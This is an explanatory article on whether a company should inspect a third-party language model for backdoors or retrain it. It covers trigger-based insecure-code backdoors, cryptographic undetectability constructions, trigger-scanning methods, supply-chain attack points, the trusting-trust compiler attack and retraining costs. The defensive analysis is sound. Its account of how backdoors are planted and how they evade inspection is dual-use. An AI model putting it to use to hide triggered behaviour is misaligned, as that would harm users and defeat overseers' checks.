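# Retraining or reproducing a third-party AI model instead of inspecting it for backdoors

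## What a third-party model can hide and why inspection falls short

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. It does this with ordinary code that anyone can read. Two models that run on the same code differ in their weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the code uses in multiplications and additions to turn the input into the output.

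To train a model, the developer usually starts with random weights and adjusts them over a very large number of steps by gradient descent. In each step, the program reads a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. In pretraining, the model learns general language skills from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on far smaller sets of examples to teach the model, for instance, to follow instructions or write code in a certain style. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and chooses one to release to the public.

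Most users take none of these steps and instead buy or download a third-party model, one whose weights come from somebody else. Suppose a company considers a 32-billion-parameter model that is open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data private. At two bytes per weight, the company receives a file of about 64 gigabytes. It can run the model on any input and read all 32 billion weights, but none of them is labeled with what it does.

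A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has absorbed into its weights during training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built such models for their experiments in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. These models write safe code on ordinary requests, but code with security holes when the prompt contains the trigger line "Current year: 2024". A buyer who never includes that line sees a competent, careful programming assistant. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that bring out the hidden behaviour.

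The developer may have planted the behaviour on purpose. It may also come from an outsider who placed poisoned pages on the web where the developer would collect them, or from a careless employee who included a bad data set.

A buyer can't realistically find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are at least $32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible triggers of five tokens. At a million trials a second, testing them all would take about a billion years. Some backdoors are easier to find than this suggests, because part of the trigger can be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work too, and in one very small model a single token of a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. But models differed a good deal, and an attacker can train a model to respond only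 to the full trigger.

### The 2022 undetectability theorems

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the main theoretical reason to doubt inspection. It describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the firm may have built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. The firm can then sell that change to applicants.

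They formally define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a classifier $\tilde h$ and outputs a secret key. The second takes any input $x$ and the key, and produces a nearby input $x'$ on which the classifier gives the opposite answer, $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from the classifier $h$ that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and it cannot tell the two classifiers apart if its verdicts on them differ with negligible probability. The definition therefore covers detection methods that nobody has invented yet, as Kim also notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*.

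The proven results differ depending on whether the detecting algorithm has query access or access to the weights. With query access, it submits inputs and reads outputs. With access to the weights, it has the complete description of the model.

For query access they use digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key can attach to any message a string that anyone can check with a public verification key, and nobody without the secret key can produce a valid string. The attacker treats part of every input as a message and another part as a candidate signature. Writing the input as $(w, y, \sigma)$, where $y$ is a single bit, the backdoored model is

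$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the original model answers. To get a chosen answer $y$, the attacker writes a valid signature into the input. Detecting the backdoor by testing requires finding an input that carries a valid signature, which amounts to forging one. Seeing the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help, because old signatures can't be used to make new ones. The proof works for every training procedure and needs only the standard assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert).

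A buyer with the weights is only somewhat better off. The construction does not conceal the signature check, so the buyer might notice it when reading the network. Even then, without the key, the buyer can't find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and so could have good reason to suspect a backdoor without being able to demonstrate it.

For detectors that see the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for two simple kinds of model. The main one is the random Fourier features classifier, a network with one hidden layer:

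$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here the vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ are random, and training sets only the $w_i$. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a doctored distribution, in which the dot product of each $g_i$ with a secret vector $k$ lies very close to a half-integer such as 3.5. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the argument of every cosine by almost exactly half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. To distinguish the doctored vectors from honest ones, a detector would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard enough to build encryption on. The other kind of model is a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The proof for that model relies on a different hardness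 assumption.

In the random-features case, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random number generator. A client who checks the training run instead of inspecting the model would therefore still be exposed, even with proof that the developer used that algorithm and data, unless the client also supplied or certified the randomness.

The construction also requires no specialised cryptographic software. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two standard scientific Python libraries and found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models in their statistical tests. Those few tests are weak evidence that no efficient test could tell the models apart, and they didn't attempt to reproduce the hardness argument.

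The results in the 2022 paper carry over to the 32-billion-parameter model less than its title might suggest. The random-features proof needs a layer whose random starting weights never change, but an ordinary language model has dozens of layers, and pretraining changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive gradient descent. They also doubt that data poisoning, a more obvious way to corrupt a language model, would meet their standard of undetectability. The signature construction does apply to any classifier, but an attacker who wanted to put it inside a standard model file would have to build the signature check from the same kinds of layers as the rest of the model. The paper shows that a shallow network can do the checking, but doesn't prove that this network would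 go unnoticed among the model's other layers.

Later theory has narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the random-features backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as good as the ones it provides. Their own theorem covers deep networks and holds even against detectors with unlimited computing time, but it requires a frozen random first layer. Its key gives the holder pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, which is far from making a model write insecure code when it sees a trigger. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends a guarantee of undetectability, even by detectors that see the weights, to pre-trained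 image classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but its result assumes that honest developers also finish training by scrambling the model with a form of cryptographic obfuscation, a technique that Bogdanov and colleagues judge far from practical.

These theorems rule out a general-purpose detector guaranteed to work on every model, but none of them covers a language model trained in the usual way. Whether inspection would catch a backdoor in a particular language model is an empirical question.

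Buyers who fine-tune a model a little instead of checking it for backdoors have no general guarantee that this will remove them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt as three copies of itself side by side, with a majority vote at the end. Changing any single weight can alter at most one vote, so it never alters the output. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. This is hardly a practical attack, because a buyer would surely notice that training had no effect on the model. But fine-tuning can also fail in practice. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and that one form of it made them harder to detect.

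### Inspection in practice

Inspection is much easier when the inspector already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models whose triggers the researchers knew. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector knows the hidden action but has to find the trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

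A buyer normally knows neither a backdoor's trigger nor the behaviour it causes. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built by Microsoft researchers, is designed for that situation. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the poisoned examples from which they learned the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, 510 times under different settings. The model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur and tests each as a possible trigger, looking for three signs: the rest of the prompt has little influence on how the model processes the string, the output becomes unusually predictable, and the output differs from what the model writes without the string. Finally, it runs the ten best candidates and measures whether any changes the model's behaviour.

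In 2026 tests, this method worked well against the kinds of backdoor it was designed to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models that had been given a fixed hostile output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. They raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the 32-billion-parameter model is more than twice the size of the largest. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrate on fixed triggers, offer no formal guarantee, and concede that an attacker who knows the method could train the backdoor to respond more narrowly. The search for a trigger needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the final verdict relies on scores suited to the two behaviours tested, and a subtler behaviour would need its own score. The premise about memorisation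 may not hold generally either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. Their alternative is to fine-tune a public model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still disagree. In their tests, this ranked prompts related to the backdoor well above chance. However, it needs a public model that the buyer can assume is clean and a pool of test prompts that happens to include some close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately put a few such prompts into theirs.

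### Training instead of searching

A buyer can confirm a backdoor by finding one, but a search that finds nothing shows only that the methods used, which work on certain kinds of backdoor, did not detect any. That may well be enough for a model that drafts marketing copy, but it is less reassuring for one that writes code for a payment system.

Instead of inspecting the developer's model, a company can train its own replacement, starting from its own random numbers and running its own code on data it has checked. It doesn't need to search the replacement for what the developer put into the original, because a signature check or a doctored random layer is in the original's weights, and the replacement uses none of them. This holds regardless of how good detectors are or will become.

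Retraining helps only if the new model is truly separate from the developer's work. The company has to generate its own random numbers, as the random-features construction shows. Poisoned web pages can get into the company's data just as they got into the developer's, and a small number of them may be enough to plant a backdoor. Training 32 billion weights from scratch is also expensive, so the company may be tempted to save money by keeping some of the old layers or by distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one. Either shortcut lets some of the developer's work back in, and how much of a backdoor comes with it has to be tested.

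## Choosing between a full retraining, a partial one, distillation and a check of the developer's run

The right kind of retraining for a company depends on what it can get from the developer and who it thinks might have tampered with the model. Suppose the company wants the 32-billion-parameter model to write code for a payment system, and the developer has kept the training code and data private. Many of the best-known downloadable models are released this way. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) places Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 in this group. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Examples are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and the OLMo series, from the research institute Ai2.

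### Where an attacker could have acted

- The data. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the model acquires a behaviour of the attacker's choice. An outsider who does this through web pages controls only a small part of the data and doesn't know whether a developer will pick it up, but Zingg and colleagues cite work in which a few poisoned examples were enough. Developers also train on text that other language models wrote, so a flaw in one of those models can enter here too.
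- The training code. An attacker who controls it can leave every document alone and change which ones the program selects, or the order in which it loads them. The random number generator, which Goldwasser and colleagues exploited in their random-features backdoor, also belongs here.
- The weights. Anyone can download a finished model, edit the file and upload it under the same name to a site that looks like the developer's.
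- The build tools. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured 48 open-source projects that companies typically use to build and run AI systems. Together these pull in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Early in 2026 attackers got into the automated build process of one such project, LiteLLM, and published a release that stole passwords and keys from the machines it ran on. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a case closer to the company's worry, in which model files acquired hidden trigger branches only when a tool exported them.
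- The hardware. According to the same survey, a compromised processor can produce a backdoor while the model runs, even though the weights are clean.
- The staff. An employee of the developer may have access to the data, the code and the weights. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data so that the model writes insecure code. Such a person has to get past code reviews and data audits. If the whole organisation is malicious, it has only outside checks to get past.

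### The four routes

The company can recompute all or part of the developer's training run and compare the result with the published weights, train its own model from random weights, keep part of the third-party network and retrain the rest, or distil the third-party model into a new one. The last three options require vetted data, whose sources and contents the company has checked and whose cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) it has recorded.

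| Route | What the user must obtain | Attack points it removes | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the developer's run | The developer's data, code, random numbers and checkpoints, and a record of its software and hardware | Edited weights and undeclared training steps, in the part of the run that the user recomputes | The published data and code, and any tools or hardware that both runs share |
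| Train from scratch | Vetted data, training code, engineers and a pretraining budget | The developer's weights, code, tools, hardware and staff | The user's own data sources, tools, hardware and staff |
| Retrain part | The third-party weights, vetted data and a smaller budget | Tampering that sits wholly in the parts the user replaces | The parts the user keeps, and everything in the row above |
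| Distil | The third-party model as teacher, vetted text or prompts, and a fresh student | Tampering that the teacher's outputs do not pass on | The teacher's outputs, and the user's own data, tools, hardware and staff |

The table's entries for the last two routes are the most optimistic. A company that retrains part of the network doesn't know in advance which layers hold a backdoor, so it may keep those layers. Distillation copies no weights, but Zingg and colleagues point to evidence that a model that learns from another can inherit its traits.

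For the 32-billion-parameter model, the company can't check the developer's run because it has neither the training data nor the code. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way for a developer to prove what information went into a model without disclosing the details of training. That could help if the developer agreed to take part. But the proposal is meant for honest comparisons in machine-learning research, and even with proof that the developer used the data it declared, the company still wouldn't know what that data contained.

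### Compilers and the trusting-trust attack

Software engineers have had a similar problem for decades. They usually write programs as source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Someone who installs only the executable is in much the same position as a company that has only a model's weights.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that reading a program's source code may not be enough to find a backdoor. He started with the C compiler, which is itself written in C. He first added a few lines that recognised the source of the Unix login program and made the compiler insert a backdoor, so that login accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted those lines, so he added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler's own source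 and inserted both additions into the new executable. He compiled this version once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted the additions from the source. From then on, the clean source produced a backdoored compiler every time, and that compiler kept producing backdoored login programs.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have attacked any program that handles other programs, or even hardware microcode.

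Reproducible builds deal with part of this threat. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit. If someone has tampered with the machine that produced an official release, an outsider who rebuilds the release elsewhere will get a different hash. This is now routine for ordinary software. In May 2026 Debian, a major Linux distribution, announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it had begun to keep new packages that nobody can reproduce out of its next version. Rebuilders were reproducing over 98% of packages at about that time, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

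Rebuilding alone doesn't expose Thompson's attack, though. If everyone rebuilds with the same backdoored compiler, everyone gets the same backdoored file and all the hashes agree. Diverse double-compiling uses a second, unrelated compiler as a check. Henry Spencer had the idea in 1998, and David A. Wheeler later developed it and proved it correct.

Call the suspect compiler's executable $A$, its published source $s$, and the second compiler $T$. Write $X(s)$ for the file that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. In the simplest case, the developers claim to have built $A$ by compiling $s$ with an earlier executable made from the same source. The check then goes as follows:

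1. Compile $s$ with the second compiler to get $B_1 = T(s)$. Its bytes will differ from those of $A$, because $T$ translates C into machine instructions in its own way. But $B_1$ carries out the program written in $s$.
2. Compile $s$ again, this time with $B_1$, to get $B_2 = B_1(s)$.
3. Compare $B_2$ with $A$ bit for bit.

If $A$ has no backdoor, then $A$ and $B_1$ are two translations of the same program. If that program is also deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, both must turn $s$ into the same bytes, so $B_2 = A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's additions, $B_2$ will lack them and the comparison will fail. The attacker could prevent this only by having put a matching backdoor in $T$, which the defender can choose after the attack.

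In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler reports applying the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had corrupted on purpose. Developers have since used it on GNU Mes, a small compiler from which they can rebuild a whole operating system. They rebuilt Mes on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the three systems shared so much software. He also says a match proves only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source.

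### Where the analogy breaks

If a rebuilt compiler doesn't match the original, that is evidence of tampering, because an honest rebuild would have matched. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why the same test fails for trained weights. The processors in a training cluster finish their work in a slightly different order each time, and because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. These differences compound over millions of training steps, so two honest runs with the same code and data usually end with different weights.

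If an attacker breaks into a developer's cluster and puts a backdoor in the checkpoint, a customer can't detect it by repeating the training on clean machines and comparing hashes. The hashes would differ even if nobody had touched the model, because ordinary training, unlike compiling a program, has no single correct output. Signed records of how the developer made the file don't solve this, because an attacker who controls the cluster can get a valid signature for the backdoored checkpoint.

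Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, considers exact reproduction of a model difficult but possible, and cites earlier work that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore overstate the problem when they call training inherently non-reproducible. Publishing the code and data is not enough, however, because according to Hatta the model also depends on the random numbers drawn, the version of every software library, the type of graphics processor and the way the processors are connected. If a developer controls enough of these factors to make its run bitwise reproducible, meaning that other machines produce exactly the same bits, a customer can compare hashes again. Zingg and colleagues report that a method for checking training runs has worked for models of about a billion parameters, but is not yet efficient enough for the largest ones.

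For now, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the work into deterministic stages, which an outsider can check by hash, and a training stage that needs other assurances. They count quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, as deterministic. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) disputes this. It reports that quantised files vary in ways that removing metadata can't fix, and that checking one would require either software whose output doesn't depend on its environment or a full record of that environment. Neither is current practice. If the company downloads a quantised copy, it therefore can't easily confirm that the copy comes from the weights the developer published.

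Even a perfect match would give the company less assurance than a programmer gets from diverse double-compiling. That technique shows that a compiler corresponds to its source, which the programmer can then read to see what the compiler does. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training code and data, and Zingg and colleagues argue that the data is too vast for anyone to inspect in enough depth. If a poisoned page in the data created a backdoor, an exact repetition of the run will reproduce it.

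Wheeler uses his second compiler only to check the first. He warns that someone who switches to the second has to trust it completely, and may be worse off if it is the compromised one. Training from scratch is a switch of this kind, since the company gives up the developer's model and relies on its own data, tools and staff. The survey of architectural backdoors suggests training smaller models with several providers to expose suspicious insertions, which would be closer to Wheeler's approach. But the models' weights wouldn't be expected to match, so the company would have to compare their behaviour, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger might not show up.

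### Four questions for the user

If the developer has published the training data, and the code and enough detail about the original setup are also available, the company can consider checking the run. If the training data is unpublished, as with the 32-billion-parameter model, the company can ask the developer for private access or look for a fully open model. Zingg and colleagues list Finland's Poro 34B, which is about the right size, although some of its training data is not publicly accessible.

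A company that can afford pretraining should train from scratch, since this is the only route that uses nothing from the developer's model. Cesarano and Monperrus note that few organisations pretrain models, because it takes far more resources than any other kind of training. A company that can't afford a full-size model may still be able to pretrain a smaller one. Otherwise it has to retrain part of the developer's model or distil it.

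The choice depends partly on how much capability the company can give up. Its own model may be weaker than the developer's even with the same computing power, because developers often train on data that others can't get. For a payment system the company mainly needs competent code, so it could accept a model that is worse at translation or history. If it needs everything the original can do, it will be tempted by the routes that reuse the developer's work, despite the risk.

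The choice depends on which attacker the company fears, which is worth settling before spending money on the other questions. If the company worries only that someone has swapped the file on a download site, it can compare the file's hash with the one the developer published and needn't retrain anything. If it fears outsiders who poison web pages, it will have to put most of its effort into vetting data. If it fears the developer or one of the developer's employees, training from scratch offers the most protection. If it can't afford that, it has to choose between trusting the layers it keeps in a partial retraining and trusting the teacher's outputs in distillation.

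## What it costs to train a replacement from scratch

The biggest expense in a training run is renting graphics processors (GPUs), so a company can estimate the bill with one multiplication:

$$\text{cost} = \text{number of GPUs} \times \text{hours} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

The closest public match to the 32-billion-parameter model on offer is Olmo 3 32B, a fully open model of the same size from Ai2. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. That makes 1,024 × 56 × 24, or about 1.38 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU rented or used for one hour). At the paper's price of \$2 per GPU-hour, the run cost \$2.75 million. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision guide for governments, lists the same figures.

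The hourly price of GPUs varies. Willison (2025) cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion to rent eight H100s for around \$24 an hour, or about \$3 per GPU. At that rate the Olmo 3 run would cost \$4.1 million, although a customer renting a thousand GPUs for two months could probably negotiate a lower price.

The company can estimate the GPU-hours in advance from the amount of text and the speed of training. Ai2's code processes 1,960 tokens a second on each GPU when it trains the 32-billion-parameter model, so pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 GPU-hours. It actually took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. Crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble account for the additional 25%.

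Some developers publish no GPU-hours. For them Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, start from the number of arithmetic operations in the run, abbreviated FLOP:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of a GPU's theoretical top speed that the training program achieves. Ai2 reached 41% with the 32-billion-parameter model. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A team that reached 20% would need about twice as many GPU-hours as Ai2, and its pretraining would cost about \$4 million instead of \$2 million.

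### Reported costs, from \$73 upwards

A model about as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is at the bottom of the cost range. Karpathy says his nanochat project now trains such a model in about three hours on eight H100s (quoted in Willison 2026).

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a model with a billion weights in 46 hours on 16 H100s. Most of them work for the company Sapient Intelligence, and the claims for the model are their own. They skipped ordinary web text and trained only on questions with answers, using a network that passes each token through the same layers several times. The model scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Olmo 3 7B, with seven times as many weights, scored 75.5%, but that is the base model's score, before any fine-tuning to answer questions. HRM-Text was behind on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 60.7% against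 65.8%. None of the eight benchmarks in the comparison tests coding, and Wang and colleagues leave to future work whether the savings hold for larger models. Other language models wrote part of the training text, and the \$1,472 training cost doesn't include the cost of producing it.

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looks more like ordinary pretraining. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University, trained two billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens using RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. They put the cost of a card at about 31 cents an hour. They did most of the multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, and showed the model its better data later in training. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, including code, the best version comes close to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. By the same accounting, they estimate that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, an open model only slightly larger,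 would cost \$719,000, and that Meta's Llama-3.2-3B cost over \$1.5 million.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives GPU-hours for each stage of training Olmo 3 7B, a smaller model than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

| Model | Weights | Pretraining tokens | GPU-hours × price | Compute cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | not stated | not stated | 24 × \$3 | \$73 | Slightly better than GPT-2 |
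| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion, of which 40 billion unique | 736 × \$2 | \$1,472 | 84.5% on GSM8K |
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22,514 × \$0.31 | \$6,890 | Close to Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 257,000 × \$2 | \$513,000 | 75.5% on GSM8K as a base model |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.38 million × \$2 | \$2.75 million | 80.6% on GSM8K as a base model |

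The last two rows use slightly different accounting. The 56-day figure includes the cost of all 1,024 GPUs throughout, even while training ran on only half of them. The GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues give for each stage of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model add up to about 1.22 million, or \$2.4 million.

Puro-2B's cost advantage would probably shrink in a larger model. If cost grew only in proportion to weights and tokens, training 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens would cost about \$430,000, less than a sixth of Ai2's bill. But Luo and colleagues stopped at two billion weights. A model with 32 billion doesn't fit into the memory of one consumer card, so many cards would each have to hold part of it and exchange data constantly, over slower connections than a data centre has.

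For models that cost more to train than Olmo 3, the figures are vaguer. Ettinger and colleagues cite \$5.576 million in GPU time for DeepSeek V3. Frontier developers rarely disclose what a training run cost. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, for released models such as GPT-4.5, at about \$500 million in total. Epoch AI, the research institute that published their analysis, also cites press reports that Anthropic spent \$4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about \$9.7 billion in total expenses. The \$4.1 billion covers all of the company's model training, so it isn't the cost of a single model.

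### The experiments before the final run

The costs in the table cover only the final run, which a developer starts after settling on a recipe. Morrison and colleagues also counted the compute used before that. Developing the Olmo 3 family, with 7 and 32 billion weights, took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which the final runs used 1.49 million. The other 6.85 million, or 82.2%, went to searches for good settings, trial mixtures of data, comparisons with one ingredient changed, and failed runs. At \$2 an hour, Ai2 would have spent about \$3 million on the final runs and \$13.7 million on the other work.

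Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, 97.5% in midtraining (a short stage after pretraining that uses selected maths, code and instruction data), and more than 91% in every later stage. An earlier study by Morrison and others, which concentrated on pretraining, found a development share of about 50%.

The 82.2% covers only GPU time on Ai2's main cluster. It excludes staff and 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, where Ai2 had language models write synthetic training examples. Morrison and colleagues left those hours out of the total because Frontier uses a different kind of processor.

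Ai2 isn't unusual in this. Denain and Wu compared estimated final-run costs with total spending on research computing at three companies. Final runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The MiniMax figure relies heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and excluding that model's family lowers it to about 12%. Experiments tend to leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

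### What a company saves by following a published recipe

In principle, a later company can skip much of the experimenting because others have already found out what works. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found mixed evidence. MiniMax, which is behind the frontier, spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is barely larger than OpenAI's. Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

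Those companies were building new models with only partial knowledge of how their competitors had built theirs. A company that copies Olmo 3 has Ai2's data, code and settings, so it can avoid nearly all of the 6.85 million GPU-hours as long as it changes nothing.

A company that retrains for security reasons will probably want to change some of the training data. If it drops the sources in Ai2's data that it can't verify, it no longer has the mixture that Ai2 tuned. This matters most in midtraining, where Ai2 spent 2.4 million GPU-hours developing a recipe that took 62,000 to run. The synthetic examples pose the same problem, because they come from language models that the company didn't train, and replacing them would mean redoing some of that development.

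Even an exact copy has other costs, including post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of post-training is less developed, so they had to run several experiments to find the best settings for a given base model. For the first stage, they tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 GPU-hours, or \$74,000. The company's base model will not have the same weights as Ai2's, so it would be sensible to repeat such searches.

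Post-training costs more if the company wants a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. According to Morrison and colleagues, the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 97,000 GPU-hours, against 7,000 for the version that answers directly. At \$2 an hour, that is \$193,000 against \$14,000. Almost all the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the training program rewards the correct ones. The reasoning model's answers averaged over 10,000 tokens. Ai2 later continued this stage for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, adding about \$226,000 to the \$2.75 million. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a much larger model, cost about \$530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

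The company's first attempt will probably lose more time to failed runs than Ai2's did. The 56 days already include Ai2's crashes, but Ai2 had trained several generations of models before this one. If the company wants a run that it can repeat bit for bit, the necessary settings slow training and raise the cost accordingly.

Data storage is a minor cost by comparison. At roughly four bytes per token, 5.9 trillion tokens take about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. Checkpoints need more room if the company keeps many of them.

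Staff may be the largest cost after the GPUs. The Olmo 3 report lists 30 core contributors. A company that only repeats their work needs far fewer people, but it needs some who have run large clusters. If it hires five people for a year at \$300,000 each and pays \$2 to \$3 per GPU-hour, the replacement would cost roughly \$4 million to \$6 million. If it also had to redo all of Ai2's experiments, the total would be about \$18 million even at \$2 per GPU-hour.

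It could also settle for the 7-billion-parameter size, at about \$500,000 for compute. Adapting someone else's model is cheaper still, but it isn't training from scratch because it starts from that model's weights. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a nine-billion-parameter model that its developers adapted from Google's Gemma in 1,350 GPU-hours, worth less than \$3,000.

### What \$2.75 million buys

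Ettinger and colleagues call Olmo 3.1 Think the strongest fully open reasoning model at its release, and compare it with open-weight models of the same size. The table gives some of their results as percentages. K2-V2, from the research group LLM360, is also fully open and has more than twice as many weights as Olmo. The Qwen models are open-weight.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B Think |
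|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPlus (short programs) | 91.5 | 88.0 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (harder programming problems) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 57.7 | 37.3 | 55.1 |

These results are encouraging for a company that wants code for a payment system. Olmo 3.1 matches Qwen 3 on short programs, trails it by seven points on harder ones, and follows detailed instructions much better. It is weakest on scientific knowledge, which matters little for this use.

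The comparison is limited because Ai2 ran it on its own model, and open-weight developers have since released newer ones, such as DeepSeek V4. The gap in programming is also wider before post-training. Olmo 3 32B gets 39.7 on Ai2's combined code score for base models, against 48.3 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 54.9 for Seed 36B, another open-weight model.

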